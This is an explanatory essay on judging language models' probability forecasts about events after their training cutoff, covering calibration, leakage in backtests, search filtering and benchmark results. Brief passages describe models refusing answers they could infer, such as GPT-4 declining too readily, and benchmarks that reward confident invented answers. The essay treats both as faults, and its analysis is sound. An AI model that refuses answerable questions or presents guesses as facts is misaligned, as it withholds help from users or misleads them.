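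Judging by calibration alone can favour the less useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave in which 100 cardinals could become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in a hundred wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the others. This looks miscalibrated, because one of the five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%. But the better-informed forecaster has the lower total Brier penalty over the 100 cardinals, about 0.85 compared with 0.99.

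The overall base rate is often too easy a benchmark. Siegert tested forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, using a score that extends the Brier score to quantities. After recalibration, the forecasts beat the historical distribution by 0.079°C, but they beat a simple forecast based on the previous summer by only 0.043°C. For facts about officeholders, the equivalent simple forecast is a survival function based on typical tenure. If a model can't beat that forecast, considering the particular minister has not improved its judgment.

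### How many outcomes does it take?

How much a single outcome shows depends on how confident the forecast was. Suppose a judge suspects that a model's 90% claims come true only 80% of the time. A miss is twice as likely if the suspicion is correct, so it doubles the odds that the suspicion is correct, while a hit barely changes them. A miss on a 99.9% claim is much more serious, because such claims should fail only once in a thousand times, and a single miss refutes a claim of certainty.

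For a group of *n* independent claims with the same stated probability *q*, the standard error of the share that prove true is

√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

If a model makes 100 claims with 90% confidence, the standard error of the share that prove true is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. If the model is well calibrated, usually between 84 and 96 of the claims will prove true. A test of this size would probably show that a model is overconfident if its 90% claims come true 75% of the time, but not if they come true 87% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 claims.

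Checking the calibration of very confident claims takes larger samples because misses are rare. A well-calibrated model that makes 100 independent claims at 99% confidence has a 37% chance of getting them all right. If its actual accuracy is 98%, it is wrong twice as often as it claims, but it still has a 13% chance of a perfect record.

### When one event falsifies many claims

These figures assume that each claim succeeds or fails on its own. Claims about the same gap often don't, because one war or recession can falsify dozens together. Suppose a model makes 100 economic claims about a gap and gives each a 90% probability. There is a 1 in 10 chance of a recession during the gap. Each claim has a 95% chance of being true without a recession and a 45% chance with one, so 90% is correct:

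0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90

But the share that prove true will rarely be near 90%. It will be about 95% if there is no recession, making the model look slightly underconfident, and about 45% if there is one, making it look badly overconfident. The standard error is 15 points, rather than the 3 it would be if the claims were independent, so the 100 claims provide only about as much information as four independent ones. Asking 10,000 questions about the same gap would not reduce the standard error.

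Adding more gaps lowers the standard error, which falls to 3.4 points with 100 claims about each of twenty separate gaps, each with its own chance of a recession. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several periods that don't overlap and moving the starting date each time, so that a single event such as the 2024 American election affects only one of the tests. But a language model has only one training cutoff, so a developer would have to collect the record over several generations of models, and the latest model may differ from its predecessors.

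Shocks that affect many outcomes at once also distort rankings of forecasters. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden fair coin that decides whether every later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads or of tails. One forecaster assumes that the tosses favour heads, another assumes tails, and a calibrated forecaster states 50% each time. The calibrated forecaster's logarithmic penalty averages 0.69 per toss in either case. The others average 0.64 if they guessed the hidden coin correctly and 0.87 if they didn't, or about 0.75 overall. The calibrated forecaster therefore has the best average across both cases, but whichever way the hidden coin lands, one of the others has a better expected score. With many forecasters on a leaderboard, the leader may well be one that took a big gamble and won.

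A model can make shared risks easier to judge by stating them. "95% if there is no recession, 45% if there is one" gives more information than "90%", and a judge can check the relevant part after learning whether there was a recession.

### Good judgements with bad outcomes

Suppose two models have the same data, which supports a 69% chance that a minister is still in office. One model gives 69% and the other gives 99%. If she is still in office, the overconfident model gets the better Brier score on this question (0.0001 against 0.096, where lower is better), even though its judgement was worse. Its scores over many similar ministers would show the overconfidence, but to judge a single case we have to look at the evidence that was available.

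People find it hard to ignore the outcome when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, one of them about a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 higher after a good outcome than after a bad one. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated this experiment with 692 participants and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

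In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, the better decision led to the worse outcome. Students read about a partner who won money for both of them whenever the partner drew a red card. The partner drew first from a "mystery deck", with an unknown mix of red and black, and then switched to an ordinary deck with 26 cards of each colour. Switching makes sense after a black card from the mystery deck, because the chance of drawing red from that deck then looks worse than even, but it doesn't make sense after a red card. Yet when the partner switched after a red card and won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the partner switched after a black card and lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

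Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be evidence of a decision's quality when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, which is often the case with a commercial language model. If a model gave a 2% chance to a resignation that then happened, the scandal behind it may already have been in the training data, so the outcome is a good reason to check what newspapers had printed before the cutoff. If they had printed nothing about it, the 2% may have been reasonable.

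Outcomes also help correct a rate for later estimates. For example, if far more than 31% of ministers leave within eighteen months, the assumed four-year tenure is too long.

Before looking at the outcome, the judge should decide what was knowable, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff in which people who knew an outcome overestimated the probability that others would have given it without that knowledge. For a model, the knowable evidence includes its training data, the date and documents in the prompt, and whatever its tools could have found. If a model could have searched for the minister's name and didn't, its training cutoff doesn't excuse a wrong answer.

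### Events that nobody will ever check

We may never find out whether a parish council voted to move a footpath in 1987, or whether an agent ran its tests before a change whose log is gone. Without knowing the outcome, we can't calculate a Brier score for these claims. We can still check how well the model's method has done on similar cases, whether its answers are consistent with each other, and whether they agree with those of other forecasters.

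Of these standards, only the record on similar cases compares a method's estimates with what happened. A developer can hide existing logs from an agent, ask how likely it is that the agent ran the tests, and compare its answers with the logs. As with surveys, though, real gaps may differ from artificial ones. For example, a crash can both destroy a log and stop the agent from finishing its tests.

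News has a similar bias. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that closes early in 2025. Newspapers stop writing about it, so a test built from later articles probably won't include a question about its third-quarter revenue, even though that question would have been fair in 2024 and the answer is zero.

Errors in the answer key also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. If 5% of the recorded outcomes are wrong, claims that are true 99% of the time will appear true only 94% of the time. Because the logarithmic score penalizes confident misses so heavily, these errors can lead it to reward excessive caution. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, where true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 5% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster scores best by keeping every forecast between 9% and 91%.

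Anyone can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 69% chance that the minister is still in office and a 40% chance that she isn't, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, penalizes this kind of mistake. Suppose exactly one of two parties will win an election and a forecaster gives each of them a 60% chance. The total penalty is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whichever party wins. If the forecaster had given each party 50%, the penalty would have been only 0.50 in either case.

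Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten such checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Their main measure of inconsistency is the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. They compared this measure with Brier scores on questions with known answers. The most informative check was whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equaled the chance of both. Forecasters that violated this rule less also had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from prediction websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles.

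Other checks were less useful. For the check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions. The test covered only a few models from 2024. Paleka and colleagues also acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks.

A model can pass many consistency checks without any information about the events it is forecasting. If it answers 50% to every question, its probabilities for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, and its answer never changes when a question is reworded. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove certain inconsistencies made them more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate. Consistency checks can therefore prove that something is wrong with a model's forecasts, but passing them is little evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

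Agreement with a prediction market or a panel of experts can add information that the model lacks. But in their later paper on evaluation, Paleka and colleagues warn that the model may have copied the forecasts it is supposed to match. Their example is a question on Manifold, a prediction website, about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning in public since May 2023. A system that finds the current market estimate can match the market without doing any forecasting. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the model the market's estimate and measuring how much the model improves on it.

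That test and the market both need a known outcome. Nobody can settle a bet on the footpath vote, so traders would have no reason to price it carefully. A panel of local historians could still give estimates, which would be most useful if the historians knew something the model didn't, such as how the council usually dealt with landowners. If they had only read the same web page as the model, their agreement would be weak support for its estimate. Judging the model by agreement would also penalise it when it was right and the panel was wrong.

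Confidence about an event that nobody can check should be judged mainly by the record on similar cases, with an allowance for how those cases differ. If the agent is right about 90% of the logs the developer hides as a test, but most logs that really disappear are lost in crashes, the developer should trust the agent's 90% claims less for the missing logs.

### A single number or a range?

The two decks in Baron and Hershey's experiment also illustrate the case for stating a range. The chance of drawing red from the ordinary deck is 50%, based on a count of the cards. For someone who knows nothing about the mystery deck, the chance there is also 50%, but only because they have no reason to favour either colour. Stating "50%" for the ordinary deck and "anywhere from 0 to 100%" for the mystery deck would show this difference. Similarly, a model's estimate of a 10% chance of resignation may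 be based on thousands of comparable quarters or on only three.

One reply is that a person betting on a single card needs a single number, the average of the possible chances. The difference between the mystery deck and the ordinary deck appears only when new evidence arrives. Suppose someone draws a red card from each deck and puts it back. If every mix of red and black was equally likely at first, the chance of drawing another red card from the mystery deck rises to about two thirds. For the ordinary deck, it stays at 50%. A model can convey this difference without a range by saying how much evidence its estimate is based on.

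Probability ranges are also hard to score. If a judge uses the middle of the range, its width makes no difference. If the judge uses whichever value in the range fits the outcome best, "0 to 100%" gets a perfect score every time. If the judge uses the value that fits worst, any single number from inside the range always scores at least as well as the range itself. A judge could instead check whether 60% to 80% of the claims given a range of "60 to 80%" prove true, but a wider range would pass this test more easily.

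A range for a quantity doesn't have this problem, because the quantity eventually has a value. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score whose penalty for a 90% interval is the width plus 20 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside. Epoch AI's interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new leader on its capabilities index contained GPT-6 Astra's score of 167, so the penalty is just the width, 8.8. A narrower interval of 165 to 166 would have had a penalty of 21, with 1 for its width and 20 for missing the score by 1.

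Probability ranges are most useful for showing how much an answer depends on a disputed assumption. Small changes to the list of past leaders can move the estimated chance that the next one comes from a new company anywhere from zero to 17%. A buyer who would postpone a purchase only if that chance exceeded 30% can decide without settling which list is right. If the buyer's threshold is 10%, the choice of list matters, and the buyer needs either more information or a best single estimate.

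## How accurate are language models about events they have not seen?

A fair test needs questions whose answers are available to the examiner but not to the model. The surest way to get them is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) describes as a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions, some from prediction markets and some from templates filled in with public data.

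Waiting to learn whether a forecast was right can take months or years, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Many researchers therefore backtest, asking the model about past events as though they had not happened yet. Backtesting risks leakage, where the model has access to information about the outcome that it is supposed to lack. To avoid leakage, researchers must choose events that happened after the model's training cutoff, or after the latest cutoff if several models answer the same questions. Each new generation of models has a later cutoff, which leaves fewer past events to test on.

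### Telling a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether older events can stand in for unseen ones if a model is told to ignore what it knows about them. The study used nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before any of the models' cutoffs and 276 after all of them. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If the models could do this, they should have done equally well on both sets.

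The study's summary gives average Brier scores of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). Metaculus users found the two sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones with predictions from the first two weeks of each question.

The 0.11 is probably the score without the instruction to forget, since the paper's opening figure labels it that way. This fits the other results. The instruction closed 48% of the 0.13 gap between the two sets, leaving about 0.07. That is close to the gaps the researchers report for models under the instruction, 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. Models told to forget therefore probably scored about 0.17 on the older questions. They still had a clear advantage from leaked knowledge, but only about half as large as the summary suggests.

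A comparison of two models gives better evidence that the cause was leakage. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek scored 0.23 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.21, so DeepSeek wasn't the better forecaster in general. Each model's score also worsened abruptly at its own cutoff.

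The leak was sometimes obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and its reasoning cited the parliaments that had ratified the accession. An automated check found no later facts in more than 98% of the written reasoning, yet the advantage on older questions remained. This advantage was largest for geopolitics (0.111) and smallest for business (0.010), perhaps because models retain widely reported outcomes better.

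However, the 0.24 is a poor measure of forecasting skill. The models received the same instruction for the newer questions, so a model that obeyed it would have ignored a year or more of relevant data. The study also treats a reasonable forecast as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords, an agreement on space exploration, in June 2025. It noted that about one country signed each month, calculated a probability of 1 − exp(−1), or 63%, and answered 67%. No country signed that month, but events given a 67% chance should fail to happen about a third of the time.

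### Better prompts and extra training

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model follow the instruction to ignore events after a cutoff date more reliably in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* Before answering, the model had to restate its cutoff in a sentence and then recall relevant facts from before that date. They tested Llama 3.3 on 900 historical events from the thirteenth century onwards, asking whether each had ever occurred and setting the cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. The correct answer was therefore always no, and a model that answered "no" whenever a prompt mentioned a cutoff would have scored 100%. Llama's success rate rose from 72% to 89.5%, so about one answer in ten still used knowledge from after the cutoff.

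The same study also included questions in which the later event was only a cause of the outcome. On these, GPT-4o succeeded 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction, 66.4% with the new prompts, and only 25.1% when told to think step by step. Longer reasoning may have given it more chances to retrieve facts it was not supposed to use.

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" prevented more leaks of later information than "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Both instructions worked better before the question than after it. The researchers then trained two small Qwen2.5 models on a stronger model's critiques, which explained whether an answer relied on facts from after a given date. The average leak rate fell by 42 percentage points in one model and 38 in the other.

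Both studies checked answers for forbidden facts, but neither measured forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues showed that a later fact can shift the probability a model gives even when the model's text doesn't mention it. A backtest can therefore be unfair even if few answers visibly leak later facts.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

Another approach is to train a model only on older text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published before 1931. Researchers can ask this model to predict later events and compare its answers with what happened.

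Researchers gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a New York Times feature and measured the surprise of each. If a model gives a text probability *P*, the surprise is −log₂ *P* bits, which they divided by the text's length in bytes. Average surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This could be because events became harder to anticipate over the first few decades, or because the language describing them became less familiar, since the measure covers every word in a description. A reader in 1930 might have expected people to reach space one day and still been surprised by the word "Sputnik". If an unfamiliar name adds 30 bits of surprise to a 100-byte description, the measure rises by 0.3 bits per byte, as much as if the model had assigned the event itself a probability about a billion times lower.

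Levine and colleagues mention no correction for unfamiliar wording and call the measurement an early attempt. Researchers could separate the two explanations by pairing each description with a false one in nearly the same words, such as one that swaps the winner and loser of an election. A model that predicted events would assign higher probability to the true versions on average.

Leakage may also have affected the curve. Despite the developers' filters, talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, and an earlier version could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Books with wrong dates or modern introductions can bring such facts into the training data. These facts would reduce the measured surprise at events of the 1930s and 1940s, which could make the peak appear later than it should.

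The model's own predictions are hard to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie described a second world war as unlikely, without giving a probability, but warned of lasting hostility in Europe and named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint. It also predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026. The fastest liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in about five days, so this answer probably came from much older text in the training data.

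### Forecasts without search

Dai and colleagues built Daily Oracle, an early large-scale test of closed-book forecasting. They used language models to write 31,510 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024, and tested eight models that are now old. Between the start and end of that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

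Accuracy began to fall before the models' training cutoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data runs to April 2024, correctly answered 81% of the true-or-false questions about 2020, 74% of those about 2023, and 64% of those about 2024. Training data with little coverage of the last months before a cutoff would produce this pattern.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain all of the decline. The researchers counted refusals as wrong, and Mixtral 8x7B refused so often that it scored only 36% on the true-or-false questions about 2024, well below chance. Most models also did worse on later questions even when they received the article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the models' outdated grasp of language.

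The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well the models could forecast. One question asked who would go on the injured list before a New York Mets baseball game on 29 May 2024, so the question itself revealed that someone had. A language model also wrote the incorrect answer choices, some of which may have been easy to rule out.

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six models for probabilities on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions sampled from Polymarket, a prediction market. They gave the models only the text of each question. The table shows the models' Brier scores.

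| Model | Training cutoff given in the study | Questions resolved by end of 2024 | Questions resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | March 2025 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |

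Predicting the overall base rate for every later question would have given a penalty of 0.216. The Claude models' penalties were 11% to 15% lower. The larger Qwen model did about as well as the base rate, and the smaller one did worse. Newer versions of Claude were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1.

The study labels all the questions in the last column "post-cutoff", but some resolved before the stated cutoffs of the newer models. The study's counts imply that this was true of 488 of the 1,152 questions Sonnet 4.6 answered (42%), but only 51 of the 1,501 Opus 4.6 answered. Opus 4.1 had the best score, and none of the questions resolved before its cutoff, which the researchers estimated from its release notes. The overlap therefore can't explain why Claude beat the base rate.

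The base rate is calculated from the outcomes, so no forecaster could have known it in advance. A score of 0.216 implies that about 32% of the questions resolved one way and 68% the other. Someone who guessed 42% instead of 32% would have scored 0.226. The benchmark is therefore slightly too strict, and Claude's advantage over a forecaster who had to guess the rate is a little larger than the study reports.

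In another respect, the benchmark is too easy because it doesn't account for the subject of each question. The study didn't compare the models' forecasts with separate base rates for weather, sports and politics, or with Polymarket's prices.

The four Claude models also tended to get the same questions wrong. Across pairs of models, the correlation between errors averaged 0.53 on the older questions and 0.75 on the later ones. Agreement among several Claude models about an unseen event is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and averaging their answers would remove little of the error.

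### Why only one study found a jump at the cutoff

Li, Wang and colleagues found that scores became much worse after the cutoff, but in the Polymarket study every model scored slightly better on the later questions.

Part of the reason is that the later Polymarket questions were easier. The two Qwen models improved by 0.021 and 0.030 on the later questions, even though Li, Li and Cong count both the earlier and later questions as after Qwen's cutoff. The Claude models improved by between 0.010 and 0.031. If Qwen's improvement measures how much easier the later questions were, knowing the earlier outcomes gave Claude little or no advantage.

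The Claude models may have been unable to use what they had learned in training because they were given only the question. Many Polymarket titles leave out the year, such as "Iceland volcanic eruption by Nov 15?", an example from another study of the same market. Even a model that had learned the date of every recent eruption in Iceland couldn't answer this from memory, because it couldn't tell which year the question refers to.

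Another likely reason is that many of the outcomes were obscure. If a model has memorized some outcomes perfectly and scores 0.24 on the rest, it must have memorized 54% of all the outcomes to average 0.11. That is plausible for Metaculus tournament questions, which often concern major news. The Polymarket sample included many questions about weather, sports and cryptocurrency, and a model is much less likely to have learned any given one of those results.

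The study's figures on trading volume support this explanation. Among questions from before the end of 2024, all four Claude models did slightly better on the most heavily traded than on the least traded, but among later questions they did slightly worse on the heavily traded ones. Memory may therefore have helped with prominent events, but too little to affect the overall score.

Asking a model to remember the outcome also affects its accuracy. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, gave models the closing date and rules of Polymarket questions from 2023 and 2024, and told them to use any memory of the outcome. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.139, compared with 0.220 on the older questions in the other study. The two studies used different questions, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

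The two studies are compatible. Telling a model to forget past outcomes doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of them, and a question without enough context may fail to bring that knowledge out. The absence of a jump at the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a test is free of leakage.

### False memories and missing memories

Bhaskara and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model's recall of past events predicts how well it forecasts similar ones. They tested four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) on 1,300 resolved Polymarket questions and 1,350 open ones. For each resolved question, they recorded whether the model recalled the outcome correctly, recalled it with errors in the details, recalled the wrong outcome, or did not recall it at all.

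They then matched each forecasting question with the ten resolved questions most similar in wording. Forecasts were worst when the model had false memories of the similar questions. Compared with memories that were right except for some details, each false memory among the ten was associated with a rise of about 0.020 in the forecast's penalty, and each missing memory with a rise of only 0.007.

For example, a model might wrongly remember that a central bank cut rates at its last three meetings and predict another cut. A model with no memory of those meetings would have to rely on a base rate. The researchers call the false memories "confident-wrong", although the models gave less extreme probabilities for them than for correct memories.

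The difference between false and missing memories is less certain than these averages suggest. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.009 to 0.031 for false memories and from 0.0003 to 0.013 for missing ones, again per question out of ten. Bhaskara and colleagues also acknowledge that their study can't rule out poor training data on a subject as a possible cause of both false memories and bad forecasts.

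Open questions have no outcome yet, so the study scores forecasts on them by the squared distance between the model's probability and the market price. This is also a problem, because a model that disagreed with the market and later proved right would get a bad score. It is unclear from the paper whether the comparison of false and missing memories used open or resolved questions.

Across all open questions, better memory of similar events was associated with forecasts closer to the market price, but the association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used a logarithmic penalty. The finding is a good reason to check a model's memories of comparable cases before trusting a forecast based on them, but it doesn't establish that false memories cause bad forecasts.

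### Forecasts with search

A model that can search for current information should forecast better, but search can also return the answer. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that resolved between March and September 2026. It accepted only questions that resolved after the model's recorded cutoff, and it limited searches to pages dated at least one day before the resolution date.

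The researchers limited results by date, but a page with an old date may contain newer text, so they also had a second model remove results that mentioned later information. This model didn't see the question or the answer, so it couldn't select results that pointed to the right option. The table shows the percentage of available credit that each of the four models earned, with harder types of question given more weight.

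| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Filtered search improved the scores by 11 to 19 points. Removing the content filter added another 13 to 16 points. Much of that second gain may have come from pages that revealed the outcome, but not all of it did, because the filter kept only about 40% to 43% of the results and also discarded legitimate material such as published schedules. Even the smallest of these increases was larger than the 11-point range between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. A ranking of forecasting systems can therefore depend more on how the tester filtered the search results than on the models.

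The filter worked fairly well. Of 10,000 checked results that it had let through, 137 (1.4%) contained facts from after the permitted date. The answer to one question also got through because it was already public in a report on a race in Monaco, dated the last permitted day.

These scores apply to forecasts made with information up to the day before a question resolves, when a model may be able to read an almost final vote count or a company's announcement. A model forecasting a year ahead would have much less information. Repeating a question didn't reliably expose mistakes, since Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer in all three attempts on 18% of the questions.

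Old search results can also make a model less accurate. When Dai and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B news articles from before its training cutoff, it sometimes did worse than with no articles.

### Have AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters?

Li, Li and Cong note that expert forecasters beat the leading language models in ForecastBench's early results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that the best AI systems had probably become as good as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected.

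Parity is hard to prove because a small test can easily miss a real difference. In the Polymarket study, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1 on 1,501 shared questions, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.017. This implies that the difference between the two models' penalties on a single question had a standard deviation of about 0.16. With 200 shared questions, the 95% interval would extend about 0.022 either side of the measured difference, a margin nearly as large as the whole advantage of some Claude models over the base rate.

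Narrowing the interval to ±0.005 would take about 3,800 independent questions. Comparing a person with a model would probably take more questions than comparing two Claude models, because two Claude models make many of the same errors. The number also rises if one event decides several questions.

The comparison is also more reliable if people and systems answer the same questions on the same day. If superforecasters answered one set of questions and newer models answered a later set, researchers have to estimate the difference in difficulty. In the Polymarket study, the later questions alone improved Qwen's scores by 0.021 to 0.030, so an error in that estimate could easily hide or create a difference of 0.01. The most convincing evidence would be a new round in which superforecasters and current systems forecast the same unresolved questions.

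Access to market prices also affects scores, because a system can score well just by repeating them. That may not matter to someone who only wants a good forecast, but such a score would be weak evidence of how the system would do on a question that no market covers, such as whether a small town's mayor has resigned.

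## Should a model estimate, abstain or search?

Suppose someone asks a model in December 2027 who the finance minister is. The model's data ends in June 2026, when Maria Lindqvist held the post. The model can decline to answer, estimate the chance that Lindqvist is still in office, or look the name up. Looking it up usually gives the best answer, but search isn't always available, and a model uses it only if it treats its own answer as possibly out of date.

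### Abstaining

A model that declines to name the current minister can't give a false name. A model's invented facts read just like its real ones, so a wrong name can end up in a letter or a database before anyone checks it. Declining can also send the user to a better source, such as the ministry's website, where finding the name takes perhaps a minute.

Refusing to answer is worse for the user when the model could have inferred the answer. For example, a model can infer that a president whose last permitted term has ended is no longer in office, but it withholds this if it replies, "I can't discuss events after my cutoff." Refusals also become uninformative when a model declines too readily, as GPT-4 did in Zhang and Choi's tests.

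### Estimating

An estimate gives the user what the model can infer. If finance ministers typically serve four years, there is a 69% chance that Lindqvist is still in office. That is good enough for settling an argument but not for engraving the minister's name on a plaque, and the user can judge better than the model how much certainty they need.

A user may mistake a model's estimate for a fact. Words such as "probably" are vague, even among people who use them professionally. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A numerical probability avoids this ambiguity, but it can suggest more evidence than the model has, and it is lost when someone copies only the name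 the model gave.

Estimates are also useless when the probability is spread over too many answers, so the model may as well abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday.

### Searching

A search can replace the inference with a current report. It takes time and costs money, and it sometimes returns false pages, so a model shouldn't search for the date of a medieval battle every time someone mentions it. Searching is worthwhile when

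chance that the stored answer is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of searching

assuming that the search finds the right answer. Suppose a wrong name would cost the user ten minutes and a search takes five seconds. Searching then pays whenever the chance of error is above 5/600, or about 0.8%. For a post with an average tenure of four years, the chance that the holder has changed passes that level about twelve days after the model's information ends.

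A model that treats its training cutoff as the present date will assign zero probability to any change since then, so it will never search. Deciding whether to search therefore relies on the same kind of estimate that searching is meant to replace.

In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. By its account, ChatGPT got all five right, Gemini missed one and Claude missed three, even with search enabled. Claude named the iPhone 17 series as Apple's newest phones, although Apple had already announced the iPhone 18 Pro. Yet Claude correctly named the winner of the 2026 World Cup, which ended in July, after the training cutoff of every Claude model then available, so it had almost certainly searched for that answer.

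The wording of the questions may explain the difference. A model whose training data ends in early 2026 has no winner stored for the 2026 World Cup, so it has an obvious reason to search. It has an answer to "What is the newest iPhone?", but nothing in that answer shows that it is out of date.

The test can't establish which chatbot is most current. One journalist ran it, and she reported no repeat attempts, barely identified the versions, and didn't record whether each chatbot had searched. If the three mistakes in Claude's and ChatGPT's ten combined answers had fallen at random, all three would have been Claude's 1 time in 12.

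### Why tests reward guessing

Models may guess partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give some credit for abstaining, but possibly less than for a fair answer that includes invented facts.

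The same paper explains why some guesses are likely to be wrong. Birthdays follow no learnable pattern, so a model can only memorise them, which is difficult when a birthday appears just once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will invent answers for at least 20% of them. This again applies the Good–Turing estimate, using single appearances to measure what the model has failed to learn. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

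Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering beats abstaining only above that threshold. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 and should answer. A model that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 and should abstain.

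The table shows the expected scores for naming Lindqvist at three levels of confidence. The 69% is the chance that she is still in office after eighteen months, and the 47% is the chance after three years.

| Confidence | Right-or-wrong grading | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 0.47 | −0.06 | −1.12 | −4.30 |
| 69% | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.24 | −2.10 |
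| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

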